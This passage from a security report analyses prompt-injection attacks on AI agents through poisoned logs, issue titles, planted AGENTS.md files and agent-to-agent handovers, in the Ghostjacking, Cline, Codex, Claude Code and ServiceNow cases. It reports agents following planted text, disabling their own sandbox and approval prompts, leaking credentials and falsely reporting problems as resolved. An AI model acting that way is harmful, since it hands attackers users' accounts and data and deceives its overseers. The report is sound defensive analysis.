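Llama's result may partly come from a tendency to carry out any command it finds in a log. It issued dangerous commands in 44 per cent of trials with harmless logs, which contained no planted instructions. Sonnet never copied the attacker's command, but in 19.4 per cent of the attack trials it issued another command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. It issued none with the harmless logs, so the planted text seems to have influenced it.

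Telling the agents to investigate without making fixes reduced the rate at which they issued the planted command to less than 2 per cent for every model except Llama, which still issued it in 30 per cent of trials. Shah recommends removing the tools as well, since a debugging agent that can only read cannot run the attacker's code or raise the attacker's privileges. The limited results of Orca's test are consistent with this.

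The strongest demonstration came in August 2026, when the security startup Tenet presented "Ghostjacking" at the DEF CON hacker conference. One version targeted companies that use Cloudflare to filter their web traffic and manage their DNS records, which direct web and email traffic to their servers. The attacker plants instructions in a request that Cloudflare's firewall blocks and logs. When someone asks an AI agent to review the log, the agent follows those instructions and changes the DNS records, sending the company's traffic to the attacker's domain. It then reports the problem as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

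The firewall correctly blocked the request. The damage depended on the agent's permissions, which SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes as read access to Cloudflare's data and write access to its settings. Tenet's attacker had no foothold inside the company, so the attack is further from conventional lateral movement than Orca's scenario. But it fits semantic lateral movement well, because the attacker's text caused a change in a system the attacker could not log in to.

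Tenet reports that the Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. The same model never issued the planted command in Shah's test, but the agents and tasks were different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The effort put into the wording may also matter. Shah used a fixed set of log entries, whereas in a separate lab test described by SecurityWeek, Tenet had one AI agent revise an attack after each refusal until the target accepted it. A low attack success rate on a fixed test may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

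Another version used Datadog, a service that monitors software for faults. Tenet found more than 2,700 Datadog keys exposed on the web, which an attacker could use to plant a false alert. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it ran the attacker's command and disclosed cloud credentials. The attacker could then use those credentials in a conventional attack, without the agent.

Estimates of how many companies are exposed vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* states that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but its figures are for how many of them use Cloudflare (42 per cent) and Datadog (48 per cent). Using either service doesn't mean a company has connected an agent to it, or given that agent the tools the attack needs. SC Media reports that Tenet counted at least 48 organisations with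 a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, including six in the Fortune 500. Tenet sells protection against rogue agents, and its findings are demonstrations with no reported victims.

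## Coding agents: the Cline package compromise and planted instruction files

The assistants in the Copilot, Jira and Prowler cases could do only what someone had built a tool for. Coding agents, which write and test software, usually also have a shell, a tool that can run any command on the computer. If planted text leads such an agent to run one malicious command, the attacker's own program can take over and carry out steps the model might have refused.

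In February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline, a coding agent that developers had installed about five million times. The credential probably leaked through an AI agent that Cline had set up to read bug reports. In October, the security company Forever Security reported that a text file in a customer's Downloads folder had led a coding agent to try to install malware.

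### The agent that read Cline's issues

Cline is an open-source project on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, usually a bug report or a request. On 21 December 2025, the maintainers added an agent to sort new issues and write a first reply. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how a stranger could have used this agent to take over Cline's releases.

Each new issue started a job on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks on temporary computers. The job gave Claude the issue, a copy of Cline's code and tools for investigating the problem, including a shell. The maintainers configured the agent so that any GitHub user could trigger it, because strangers write most of the issues that need a first reply.

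The job inserted the issue's title, written by a stranger, directly into the agent's prompt, among the Cline instructions that the model is supposed to follow. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the model received the attacker's email as retrieved material.

Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, using a private API key. In every attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the command planted in the title, though Khan doesn't say how many attempts there were. It was a routine-looking command to install a software package. Packages can run their own scripts during installation, so the model had no chance to inspect the code that ran.

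### From the triage job to the release job

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the triage job on GitHub could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. The only secret it could directly access was the key for Cline's Anthropic account. Going by those permissions, an attacker who took over the agent could have run up Cline's Anthropic bill and posted unwanted replies on issues.

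The permissions didn't cover the GitHub Actions cache, where jobs can save files, such as downloaded software libraries, so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. Any job on a project's main branch can write to the same cache, even if nobody set the job up to use it. At about 2 a.m. UTC, a nightly job loaded libraries from the cache and published a test version of Cline's software. This job held the tokens for publishing to npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, and to two editor extension stores, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX.

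An attacker with code running in the triage job could therefore leave altered libraries in the cache and wait for the nightly job to load them. GitHub doesn't let jobs overwrite a cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. But GitHub discards old entries when a cache exceeds its size limit, so an attacker could push out the real ones by filling it. Until November 2025 GitHub checked for this once a day. It then began discarding entries as soon as the cache passed the limit, which made the attack much faster.

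Cline's production releases didn't use the cache and needed a maintainer's approval, but anyone who stole the tokens for nightly releases could publish to ordinary users without that approval. The tokens worked for both kinds of release because the extension stores tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under one identity. On npm, both versions of its command-line program were in the same package.

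Only the first step in this path depends on how a model interprets text. The table separates that step from the ordinary attacks that follow and lists the public evidence for each.

| Step | Kind of attack | Evidence that it happened to Cline |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title leads the agent to run the attacker's code | Semantic | None direct; Khan reproduced it in a copy of the repository |
| That code replaces files in the shared cache | Build-system attack | Unusual failures in the nightly jobs |
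| The nightly job loads the files and leaks its tokens | Build-system attack | The same failures, and an anonymous claim to hold the tokens |
| Someone publishes a package with a token | Use of a stolen credential | Cline confirms it |

Khan and Cline both point out that none of the individual techniques was new. The agent made the first step, running code in the project's build system, available to anyone. An outsider would previously have needed to get a code change accepted, compromise a maintainer or find a badly configured job. Cline now says that giving a model a shell in a job that reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

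### The disclosure and the unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan made further attempts over the next five weeks, including a direct message to Cline's chief executive, but got no substantive answer and so published the details on 9 February.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage agent |
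| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the agent and starts replacing its credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes cline 2.3.0 on npm without authorisation |
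| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 17 February, 11:30 a.m. | Cline marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of Khan's post. It replaced the tokens for the two extension stores, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline checked its work on an npm page that listed the organisation's tokens. The page showed no active tokens because it didn't display the exposed token's type. After Khan passed on the anonymous email, Cline replied that it had replaced every publishing credential, and it corrected this only after the unauthorised release.

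Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added line that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. People who installed that version of the command-line program during those eight hours got OpenClaw without asking for it. Khan's concern about millions of developers was mostly about the editor extensions, which were unaffected. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the public security advisory, lists the severity as low.

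The harm was small mainly because of what the intruder chose to publish, who could have used the same token to put any program into the package. Khan notes that editor extensions run with all the user's permissions and often have access to passwords, login keys and source code, and a command-line coding agent would normally have similar access.

### How the token was probably stolen

None of the earlier cases has a known victim, so it matters whether the Cline compromise began with planted text. The public evidence confirms that someone stole an npm token and used it to publish version 2.3.0. It doesn't establish that this person used every step Khan had described, and it is weakest for the planted text.

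The advisory refers to "a compromised npm publish token" but does not explain how the token was stolen. In its post-mortem, Cline describes the path through the triage agent under the heading "How did it happen?", but only as something an attacker could have done. Neither Cline nor Khan identifies an issue containing planted instructions or a log of the agent following them.

There is better evidence that someone tampered with the cache. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly jobs failed in their final clean-up step and produced no output. Khan had released an open-source tool that demonstrates this kind of cache attack, and a silent failure at that step is a known sign of it. In one of the failed jobs, the cache entry apparently lacked the libraries it should have contained but had still changed the clean-up step.

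To write to that cache, someone had to run code in a job on Cline's main branch. The triage agent let anyone with a GitHub account do this, so Khan calls it "the most obvious path". But Khan also writes that the actor's first route is unclear, and at the time could not tell whether the actor was an attacker or another researcher. The anonymous email on 10 February is consistent with someone having already taken the tokens, though its author could have learned about them from Khan's post the day before. The release a week later makes the claim about the npm token much more believable.

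Some accounts omit this uncertainty. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" eight days after the disclosure. That can't be literally true, because Cline had removed the triage agent by then. If the token did leak through the agent, the theft began before Cline removed the agent, and possibly before Khan's post. An attacker wouldn't have needed the post. According to Khan, Aikido Security had already published research on the same configuration mistake, and the tool for attacking the cache was public.

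A planted issue title is still the most likely cause of the compromise. The project had an agent that would run a stranger's commands, the expected traces appeared in its cache, and an outsider then used one of the tokens that this path exposed. But this is an inference from opportunity and timing. Khan concludes that the case is "an in-the-wild example" of an agent's weakness leading to a build-system attack, which is a stronger claim than the rest of the post supports.

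### A file of instructions in the Downloads folder

In the second case, Forever Security has the planted text and saw an agent act on it, but nobody knows who planted it or how.

Forever Security sells software that monitors AI agents on company computers. *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026 by its researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, describes an alert from a customer's machine. A coding agent was about to install function-color, an npm package from a known malware campaign, but Forever's software blocked the installation before any code ran. The researchers traced the instruction to install the package to a file called AGENTS.md in the user's Downloads folder.

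An AGENTS.md file is a plain text document where developers leave standing instructions for coding agents, such as how to run a project's tests. This one looked like engineering guidelines. A section near the end presented installing function-color as part of setting up the project's tools.

Forever argues that a website put the file there. Browsers can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval, and the website controls the file's name and contents. The researchers built a page that did this, but they didn't show that the file in this case arrived that way. Forever told BleepingComputer that it couldn't determine how the file had arrived.

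David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that when BleepingComputer tried the demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though each showed its usual download notification, and Brave asked for approval first. So an attentive user might notice the file arrive. Forever responds that agents now do some of the browsing themselves. About a quarter of the agent sessions it monitors open a real browser, often with nobody watching the screen.

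### How a download gains the standing of project instructions

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, looks for an AGENTS.md file at startup and reads it before doing any work. If Codex can't identify the current project, it checks the folder where the user started it. Codex adds the file to its instructions based only on the file's name and location, and nothing records who wrote it.

An AGENTS.md file is a set of instructions, so a model that follows a planted one correctly treats it as instructions but attributes it to the wrong author. In EchoLeak and the Jira attack, by contrast, the model treated information as a request. Even a model that perfectly distinguished its user's messages from tool output might follow the planted file, because the software around the model had already given the file authority. Cline's triage job gave a stranger's issue title authority in much the same way.

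OpenAI anticipated part of this problem. Markovic (2026), writing for Help Net Security, reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder. But Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there, and because the trust applies to the folder, it also covers files that arrive later. That is reasonable for a project folder, which mostly changes when the user or a colleague changes it, but it makes much less sense for Downloads, where any website can add files.

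Operating systems ask the user before running a program from the internet for the first time. Text files have never needed this warning because they couldn't do anything by themselves. But when a coding agent is working in the folder, a text file can lead to the same result as a program.

Claude Code has its own instruction file, called CLAUDE.md. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that since September 2026 Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md when the folder has no CLAUDE.md. This is convenient for developers who use several agents, but it also lets an attacker reach both products with one file name. The same wording may not work on both.

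Attackers have planted other kinds of file in software projects, and some of these work without AI. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file, distributed in a folder labelled as a coding challenge, that security products failed to detect for several days. When someone opens the project, an ordinary code editor reads the file, which leads the user to download and run the attacker's code. Google's analysts linked the file to a threat actor they were already tracking. Of the two attacks, only the AGENTS.md one is semantic, because Codex has to interpret a paragraph of prose and act on it, while the editor processes a setting in a fixed format. Attackers can also use documentation. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that coding agents have installed previously unregistered packages named in files written for AI readers.

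### The tests on Codex and Claude Code

Forever ran the attacker's file, unchanged, on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. When the researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it edited its own settings and then installed the package. Markovic reports that this happened in more than 90 per cent of attempts.

Most of those attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. The 90 per cent therefore measures how often Codex obeyed the file, and is weak evidence of how much damage the malware would have done. The real package might have done little on a Mac. David notes that the campaign behind function-color delivered malware to Windows computers, while the planted file relied on a macOS feature to run the installation.

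The disguise seems to have mattered a great deal. The file was 13 kilobytes, or roughly 2,000 words, and most of it was ordinary engineering advice. Markovic reports that coding agents refuse a short request to install a package. This is consistent with experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Pandey and Bhujang, in which blunt commands rarely worked but text that imitated its surroundings often did.

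For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a new file, inspired by the attacker's but with a different aim. Claude Code sends each request over the internet to Anthropic's model. The planted CLAUDE.md contained an instruction to save a small settings change that would send those requests to a server the attacker controlled, which the file described as a company's internal gateway.

Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change, and it often refuses changes that look wrong. The researchers found it much harder to fool than Codex, but it still made the change about half of the time. Each redirected request carries the user's login token, which the attacker's server can record.

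The two rates are not a fair comparison of the products, because Codex was tested with a real attacker's file and Claude Code with one that Forever's researchers had written to suit it. The requested actions also differed, and a company gateway is a plausible setting, perhaps more so than an unfamiliar package. Forever's researchers devised the whole Claude Code attack, and there is no sign that anyone has used it against a victim.

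Forever found that about half of its customers had someone running a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Claude Code alone accounted for more than 1,300 sessions there, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they just downloaded. These figures come from companies that bought agent monitoring, and such companies may use coding agents more than most.

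Forever also tells security managers that nobody has to "click anything or make a mistake" for the attack to work, and that every employee who uses both a coding agent and a browser is exposed. The first claim depends on whether starting an agent in Downloads counts as a mistake. The second goes too far, because this file would not work against an employee who starts agents only in project folders, even if a website had saved it.

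### Changes that outlast the planted text

Deleting the AGENTS.md file would not have ended the attack on Codex. Codex had edited settings that apply to the whole computer, adding an entry for what looked like a project helper program. Codex starts such programs when it launches, so every later session would run the attacker's command, whichever folder the user was working in. Opening Downloads once could therefore expose the user's most sensitive project later.

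The file also contained instructions to start a second copy of Codex with the approval prompts and the sandbox switched off, so the second copy would run without any restrictions the user had chosen for the first. Some users turn off the prompts themselves. Backslash Security, another company that sells protection for agents, examined Codex's mode for unattended work. In that mode, Codex still reads AGENTS.md before the user's task and doesn't ask for approval before each command.

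The traffic redirect in the Claude Code test also persists as a saved setting. It may be even harder to notice, because if the attacker's server forwards each request to Anthropic and returns the answer, Claude Code could keep working normally while the attacker reads the traffic.

In the Cline path, the cache serves a similar purpose. GitHub destroys the triage agent's temporary computer when the job ends, which ought to limit what an attacker can do. But files in the cache remain, and the nightly job can load them hours later on a different computer. Cline's post-mortem mentions the temporary environment as one reason its source code was safe. That was correct for the source code, which the job had no permission to change, but the temporary computer did not protect the cache.

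An agent, or code it has started, can write to all of these places, and other software later trusts what is there. An investigator who looks only for the original text may find that an attacker has closed the issue or the user has emptied the Downloads folder, while the altered setting or cached file still works.

Forever concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as designed. This is Forever's opinion, not a statement from either company, and Forever has a commercial interest in it because it sells monitoring. Forever also says that agents trust a folder "as if the user filled it", which is a design choice the vendors could change. Codex could ask again when a new instruction file appears in a trusted folder, or refuse to treat Downloads as a project. Either change would inconvenience some users, but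 it would be a refinement of Codex's existing rule about trusted folders.

### From planted text to stolen credentials

By 17 February, the Cline attack no longer involved an AI agent. Cline had removed its triage agent eight days earlier. The intruder published the package with a valid npm token, which npm would have accepted however it had leaked. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* notes that the package's metadata points to a long-lived token, used to bypass the trusted publishing process the maintainers had set up. Security teams have dealt with stolen publishing tokens for years, and they usually respond by revoking the token, checking every recent release and warning users.

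The Claude Code attack makes the same transition almost immediately. The planted file has to persuade the agent only once. The attacker then has the user's login token and, according to Forever, can take over the account. Restoring the settings would stop further requests from reaching the attacker's server, but the user would also have to invalidate the stolen token. In the Codex attack, the attacker gets a program that runs under the user's account and can look for credentials without further help from the model. Tenet's attack through Datadog, in which Claude Code disclosed cloud credentials, also made this transition.

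As with the access tokens in the Supabase demonstration, a stolen credential can let an attacker do more than the agent itself could. Cline's triage agent couldn't publish anything, but the attack that started with it led to a token that allowed publishing. A credential's limits can also reduce the harm. The npm token worked for only one package, which is partly why the unauthorised release never reached people who used Cline through their editor.

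The advisory for cline 2.3.0 describes a compromised token and an unauthorised package, but gives no reason to think an AI agent was involved. Other compromises that look like ordinary credential theft may also have started with planted text, though there is no way to tell from the Cline case how many.

Cline removed the triage agent and decided that any replacement would have read-only access and no shell. It also stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. The release job now authenticates to npm each time it publishes instead of using a stored npm token, so there is no long-lived token to steal. An attacker with code inside the release job might still be able to publish from there, so the cache change matters too. After revoking a credential, Cline now tests whether it still works instead of relying on a list of active tokens.

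## From one agent to a more privileged one: ServiceNow and the 2026 MCP findings

In the Cline path, an attacker moves through a shared cache from the triage agent to the release job, which involves no AI. Many companies now run several agents that can ask each other for help. This also allows second-order injection, in which planted text manipulates one agent into passing the attacker's request to another agent with more authority.

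AppOmni, a company that sells security for business software, demonstrated this in 2025 on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT support and other internal work. In 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin described a broader version called "protocol pivoting" and reported flaws that Google and others fixed. Those flaws are a familiar type of web vulnerability, and their public records don't describe instructions spreading from agent to agent.

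### How agents find and call each other

An agent can find its tools through MCP. An MCP server lists each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts, and the agent chooses among the tools, according to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026). Agents can find and call other agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) says A2A also works between agents from different developers. Some products, including ServiceNow's, have their own way of connecting agents.

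Which agent can do a job and whose permissions apply to the work are separate questions. In some systems, the agent uses the permissions of the person who started the conversation, so a junior employee can't use it to open files that are closed to junior staff.

In others, the agent or its tool server uses its own account for everyone. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49257* describes an extreme case, an MCP server for the Apache Pinot database that used its own stored credentials for every call and by default didn't require callers to log in. Anyone who could connect to it could read or change the database with the full rights of the server's account.

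Under either arrangement, an agent's permissions don't depend on who wrote the text it reads. If the agent uses its user's permissions, an attacker gains most when that user is an administrator. If the agent has its own account, a question from any employee may be enough to trigger the attack.

### The ServiceNow test

Now Assist is ServiceNow's AI platform. When one of its agents can't finish a task alone, a background component called the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable agent, and another, the AiA ReAct Engine, passes the task to it. AppOmni reports that most users, and even administrators, don't know these components exist.

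Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research on this kind of software, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One agent categorised IT incidents, which meant reading and summarising tickets. The other could read, create and update tickets and similar records.

Costello also created an account with few permissions. It could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and it had no access to the two agents. From this account, Costello filed a ticket with instructions in its description field.

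When the administrator had the categorising agent work on the ticket, the agent followed those instructions and enlisted the record-management agent. Although ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on the whole time, the two agents copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read them.

The attacker got the data back the same way as in the Jira demonstration, through a ticket the attacker was allowed to read. But the Jira assistant could both read internal records and write the reply. The categorising agent needed help from other agents, so on its own it would have been a much less attractive target. Someone who reviewed only that agent's tools might have concluded that a hostile ticket could at worst cause a misleading summary. With discovery switched on, the reviewer would have needed to check the tools of every agent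 on the team.

The record-management agent was more powerful only because of its tools. By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the user who started the interaction, so both agents had the administrator's access. If a junior support worker had opened the same ticket, the agents would have had only that worker's permissions, and the copying might have failed. This rule is normally sensible because it stops employees from using agents to exceed their own access, but here it let the ticket's author exploit the administrator's access.

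In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to get an agent to give the attacker's account the administrator role. Where ServiceNow could send email, Costello could also send records out of the company. The role change is much more serious than the leaked ticket, because the attacker could then log in as an administrator and would no longer need an agent. AppOmni gives less detail about these tests and no success rate for any of them.

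### The default settings and ServiceNow's response

Three default settings let the agents find each other, and a fourth determined whose permissions they used.

| Setting | Default at the time | Effect in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Both available models supported discovery | Agents could look for other agents |
| Team | Agents in the same chat channel joined one team | The two agents could reach each other |
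| Discoverability | On for every published agent | The Orchestrator could select the record-management agent |
| Permissions | Those of the user who started the interaction | Both agents had the administrator's access |

The attack also required tools that run without a person's approval. In ServiceNow's supervised mode, the user reviews each action before it happens. An administrator who had asked for help with one ticket, and then had to approve copying a different ticket into it, would have had good reason to refuse. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* gives the default set-up as the condition for the attack but leaves out the importance of the approval setting. A company could keep every discovery default and still have a chance to stop the attack by supervising the tools that change records.

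ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to make this clearer. TechRadar reports that the company had no plans to change the product. Costello accepts that the software worked as designed, and finds this more worrying. The Hacker News (2025) quoted Costello in November as saying that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" but is expected under certain default options.

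The disagreement is about the defaults. ServiceNow can fairly argue that customers want agents to help each other and that administrators can change every setting involved. That argument is weaker if administrators don't know what the settings do, and AppOmni reports that users often don't realise the platform has grouped their agents into a team. ServiceNow also had more control than Atlassian did in the Jira case, because it supplied the agents, the software connecting them, the default model and the database. It could have left discovery off by default and let administrators switch it on.

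AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents, so it benefits if customers find this alarming. But most of its advice concerns settings that customers already have. It recommends supervised mode for any tool that changes records or sends email, and a separate team of agents for each task. It acknowledges that separate teams don't stop an agent from following planted text, and only limit the harm to what that agent's team can do.

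### How the origin of a request gets lost

Suppose the online shop from the start of this report has split its assistant into an orders agent, which reads orders and answers questions about them, and a refunds agent, which can pay money out. A customer uses the comments box to ask for a refund to a new bank account. Later, an employee asks the orders agent to summarize recent orders, and the agent follows the request in the comment.

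| Step | What the recipient gets | Apparent sender | Whose aim it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website saves the order | A customer's comment | The customer | The customer's |
| The orders agent looks up the order | A database result that includes the comment | The database | The customer's |
| The orders agent contacts the refunds agent | A request for a refund | The orders agent | The customer's |
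| The refunds agent calls the payment system | A valid payment instruction | The refunds agent | The customer's |

When the orders agent reads the comment, the software still labels it as the output of a tool, though Ye and colleagues found that models don't reliably respect such labels. Ordinary software could also trace the text to a field that customers fill in.

The handover removes this information. The orders agent writes a new message, perhaps entirely in its own words, and the refunds agent receives it as a request from another agent. Nothing in the message shows that a customer's comment prompted it. A filter for planted instructions would probably not flag the message, because the refunds agent exists to handle refund requests.

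Checking the sender's identity more carefully, for example with a digital signature, wouldn't help, because the message really did come from the orders agent. To judge the request, the refunds agent would need to know what the orders agent had read and that the employee had asked only for a summary. If the message included either fact, the refunds agent, or a simple program checking its incoming messages, would have grounds to refuse. Agents that communicate through a shared file or database can lose the same information.

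The permissions don't show the customer's part either. The payment system checks whether the account being used, the employee's or the refunds agent's, is allowed to issue refunds, but it never checks whether the customer is allowed to.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a related problem in A2A called "agent session smuggling", in which a malicious agent hides instructions among the ordinary messages of a conversation with another agent. The attack works because A2A lets agents remember recent exchanges and build on them. The attacker has to control one of the agents, which is much harder than filing a ticket but may be realistic where a company's agents exchange messages with agents run by other firms.

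*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which an outside agent led an internal MCP tool to perform sensitive operations. No message broke the protocol's rules, and no component exceeded its permissions. Anyone who checked each step of the refund separately would likewise find no violation.

### Protocol pivoting

*Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint Mohiuddin posted on 24 May, describes how an attacker can enter through one protocol and then use the trust between agents to reach something available only through another. In the first of three scenarios, planted text reaches an agent through an MCP tool, and the agent uses A2A to pass the task to an agent with more privileges. In the second, a malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one over A2A to gain access to MCP tools. In the third, text that arrives through one protocol influences what an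 agent does through another. Mohiuddin calls this a new class of attack, although *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) had already described the abuse of trust between agents as an established technique.

Mohiuddin developed the idea in a June 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft, Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, lists Mohiuddin under the name Syed. It is a working document, not an adopted standard. It describes an attack in four steps:

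1. A planted instruction enters content that an agent reads.
2. The agent calls an MCP tool that contacts an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task to another agent, which "inherits the originating agent's trust".
4. That agent negotiates with an outside service under the original agent's identity.

The third step is the handover from the shop example. The draft reports no test of the sequence and calls the subject an area for further analysis. It does report tests of mcp-safeguard, Mohiuddin's program for finding flaws in MCP servers, but only on servers built for testing. The draft leaves tests on servers in real use to future work.

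Mohiuddin later reported some results on real software. In a check of 14 official servers from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, a version of the program that examines source code found the expected flaw in nine of ten known cases, according to the program's documentation, Cognivators' *mcp-safeguard*. This is evidence that the program can find coding errors, but it doesn't test whether one agent will pass an attacker's instructions to another.

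### Server-side request forgery

The flaw Google fixed allowed server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attack that makes a server send a web request to an address the attacker can't reach directly. Servers inside a company can often connect to internal services that are closed to the public. Some cloud machines can also fetch credentials from a special internal address, so a forged request to that address may reveal a key to the company's cloud account.

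SSRF attacks predate AI agents and don't require them. But MCP servers are good targets for SSRF because many are built to fetch things on request, and they often hold credentials. SC Media's *Grafana fixes critical SSRF flaw affecting Grafana MCP servers* quotes the security company Pillar on another case: "The caller provides the instruction and the server provides the reach."

Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox, its software for connecting agents to data sources. The public vulnerability record, MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), explains that the software ran some checks on its inputs. But if a website replied with a redirect, an instruction to go to another address, the toolbox followed it without checking where it led. An attacker could use this to send the toolbox to an internal service.

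The attacker could do this directly if the toolbox was reachable, without a login or a language model. The record also mentions a "malicious data-driven prompt" as a possible source of the harmful input, so planted text could do it too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65056* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a planted-text attack on mcp-webresearch, an MCP server that lets a model browse the web. The text influences which address the model requests, and the server's browser opens an internal page. The page's contents, which may include credentials, then go into the model's context.

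This is a mixed case of semantic lateral movement. The attack starts with the attacker's text but crosses the boundary through a software flaw, which a programmer can fix by checking every address before the server connects to it, including after a redirect. Costello's test involved no forged web request. The record-management agent used a correctly working tool on records the administrator was allowed to read, so the fix to Google's toolbox would not have prevented that attack. The SSRF flaw could also exist at a company with only one agent, where there is no second agent to deceive.

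### Who fixed what

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists five organisations that Mohiuddin says fixed the same SSRF flaw in their MCP servers: Google, the bank JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency DINUM and an Indonesian city. The evidence is much stronger for Google than for the others.

| Organisation | Flaw | Evidence of the fix |
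|---|---|---|
| Google | SSRF in MCP Toolbox | A public record that credits Mohiuddin, and a fixed version |
| JPMorgan, Weaviate, DINUM and an Indonesian city | SSRF in their MCP servers | Mohiuddin's statement, reported by Stanciuc |
| GitHub | An access token sent to the wrong server | Mohiuddin's documentation, which cites a specific code change |

Google's flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google published the record at the end of July 2026 and rated the severity 8.0 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the US government's entry for the flaw, repeats Google's rating and adds none of its own. The record includes CISA's assessment from when Google published the flaw, which lists exploitation as "none".

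GitHub isn't among the five. Its MCP server attached the user's GitHub token to a request regardless of the destination, so a request to the wrong server could have exposed the token. Mohiuddin wrote the fix, which GitHub accepted on 18 August. Cognivators' page lists only Google and GitHub under credited fixes, though it may predate the others. The page also mentions flaws in government MCP servers, but links them to a different problem, in which a server sends a user to an unchecked address during login.

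Some coverage goes further than these records. The headline of a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), says that AI agents have learned to infect each other with commands. Antipov writes that Mohiuddin showed chains in which one component passes a planted instruction to the next as an ordinary work request, and that the recipient may check such a request less strictly than outside input. The report describes the handover problem well, but it names no company whose agents passed on instructions this way.

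Both flaws Antipov describes are in MCP servers. One was in Google's server, and Google fixed it in version 1.5.0. The other, in a data-export server from the security company Rapid7, let an attacker insert text into a database query and had a severity score of only 2.7. An attacker might use either flaw as one step in a longer attack through several agents, but neither is evidence that such an attack has worked. Google and the four other organisations therefore did not confirm that instructions can spread between their agents.

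Ordinary flaws in MCP software seem to be common. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the company Alt Security found dozens, including some in software from Amazon Web Services. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of those it reported privately still had no fix in late November.

Researchers have only recently begun to study the connections between agents as closely as the tools. *A2ABreak* (2026), a September analysis of the A2A protocol, notes that the protocol's security has received limited attention. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) examines the same crossing from MCP to A2A as Mohiuddin's first scenario, but tests for leaked data instead of planted instructions. It measures whether an agent copies data from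 a local MCP tool into a message to a remote agent, and how marking the data confidential or public changes this.

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* argues that earlier work on A2A found weaknesses in the protocol's trust model without showing how an attacker could turn them into a complete attack. It proposes one that combines planted text with A2A. The text leads an agent to install a program that contacts the attacker, who then sends commands and collects data. As in the Cline path, the attacker no longer needs the agent once that program is running.

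## The conditions that let low-trust text reach privileged tools

The attacks on Copilot, Jira, Cline and ServiceNow involved different products and different kinds of harm, but they depended on the same five conditions:

1. An attacker can write to a source.
2. An agent reads that source during its normal work.
3. The text changes what the agent proposes to do.
4. The agent, or another agent it can influence, has authority over a sink, meaning a tool call with consequences, such as changing an account, publishing code or sending data out.
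5. No check outside the model stops the call.

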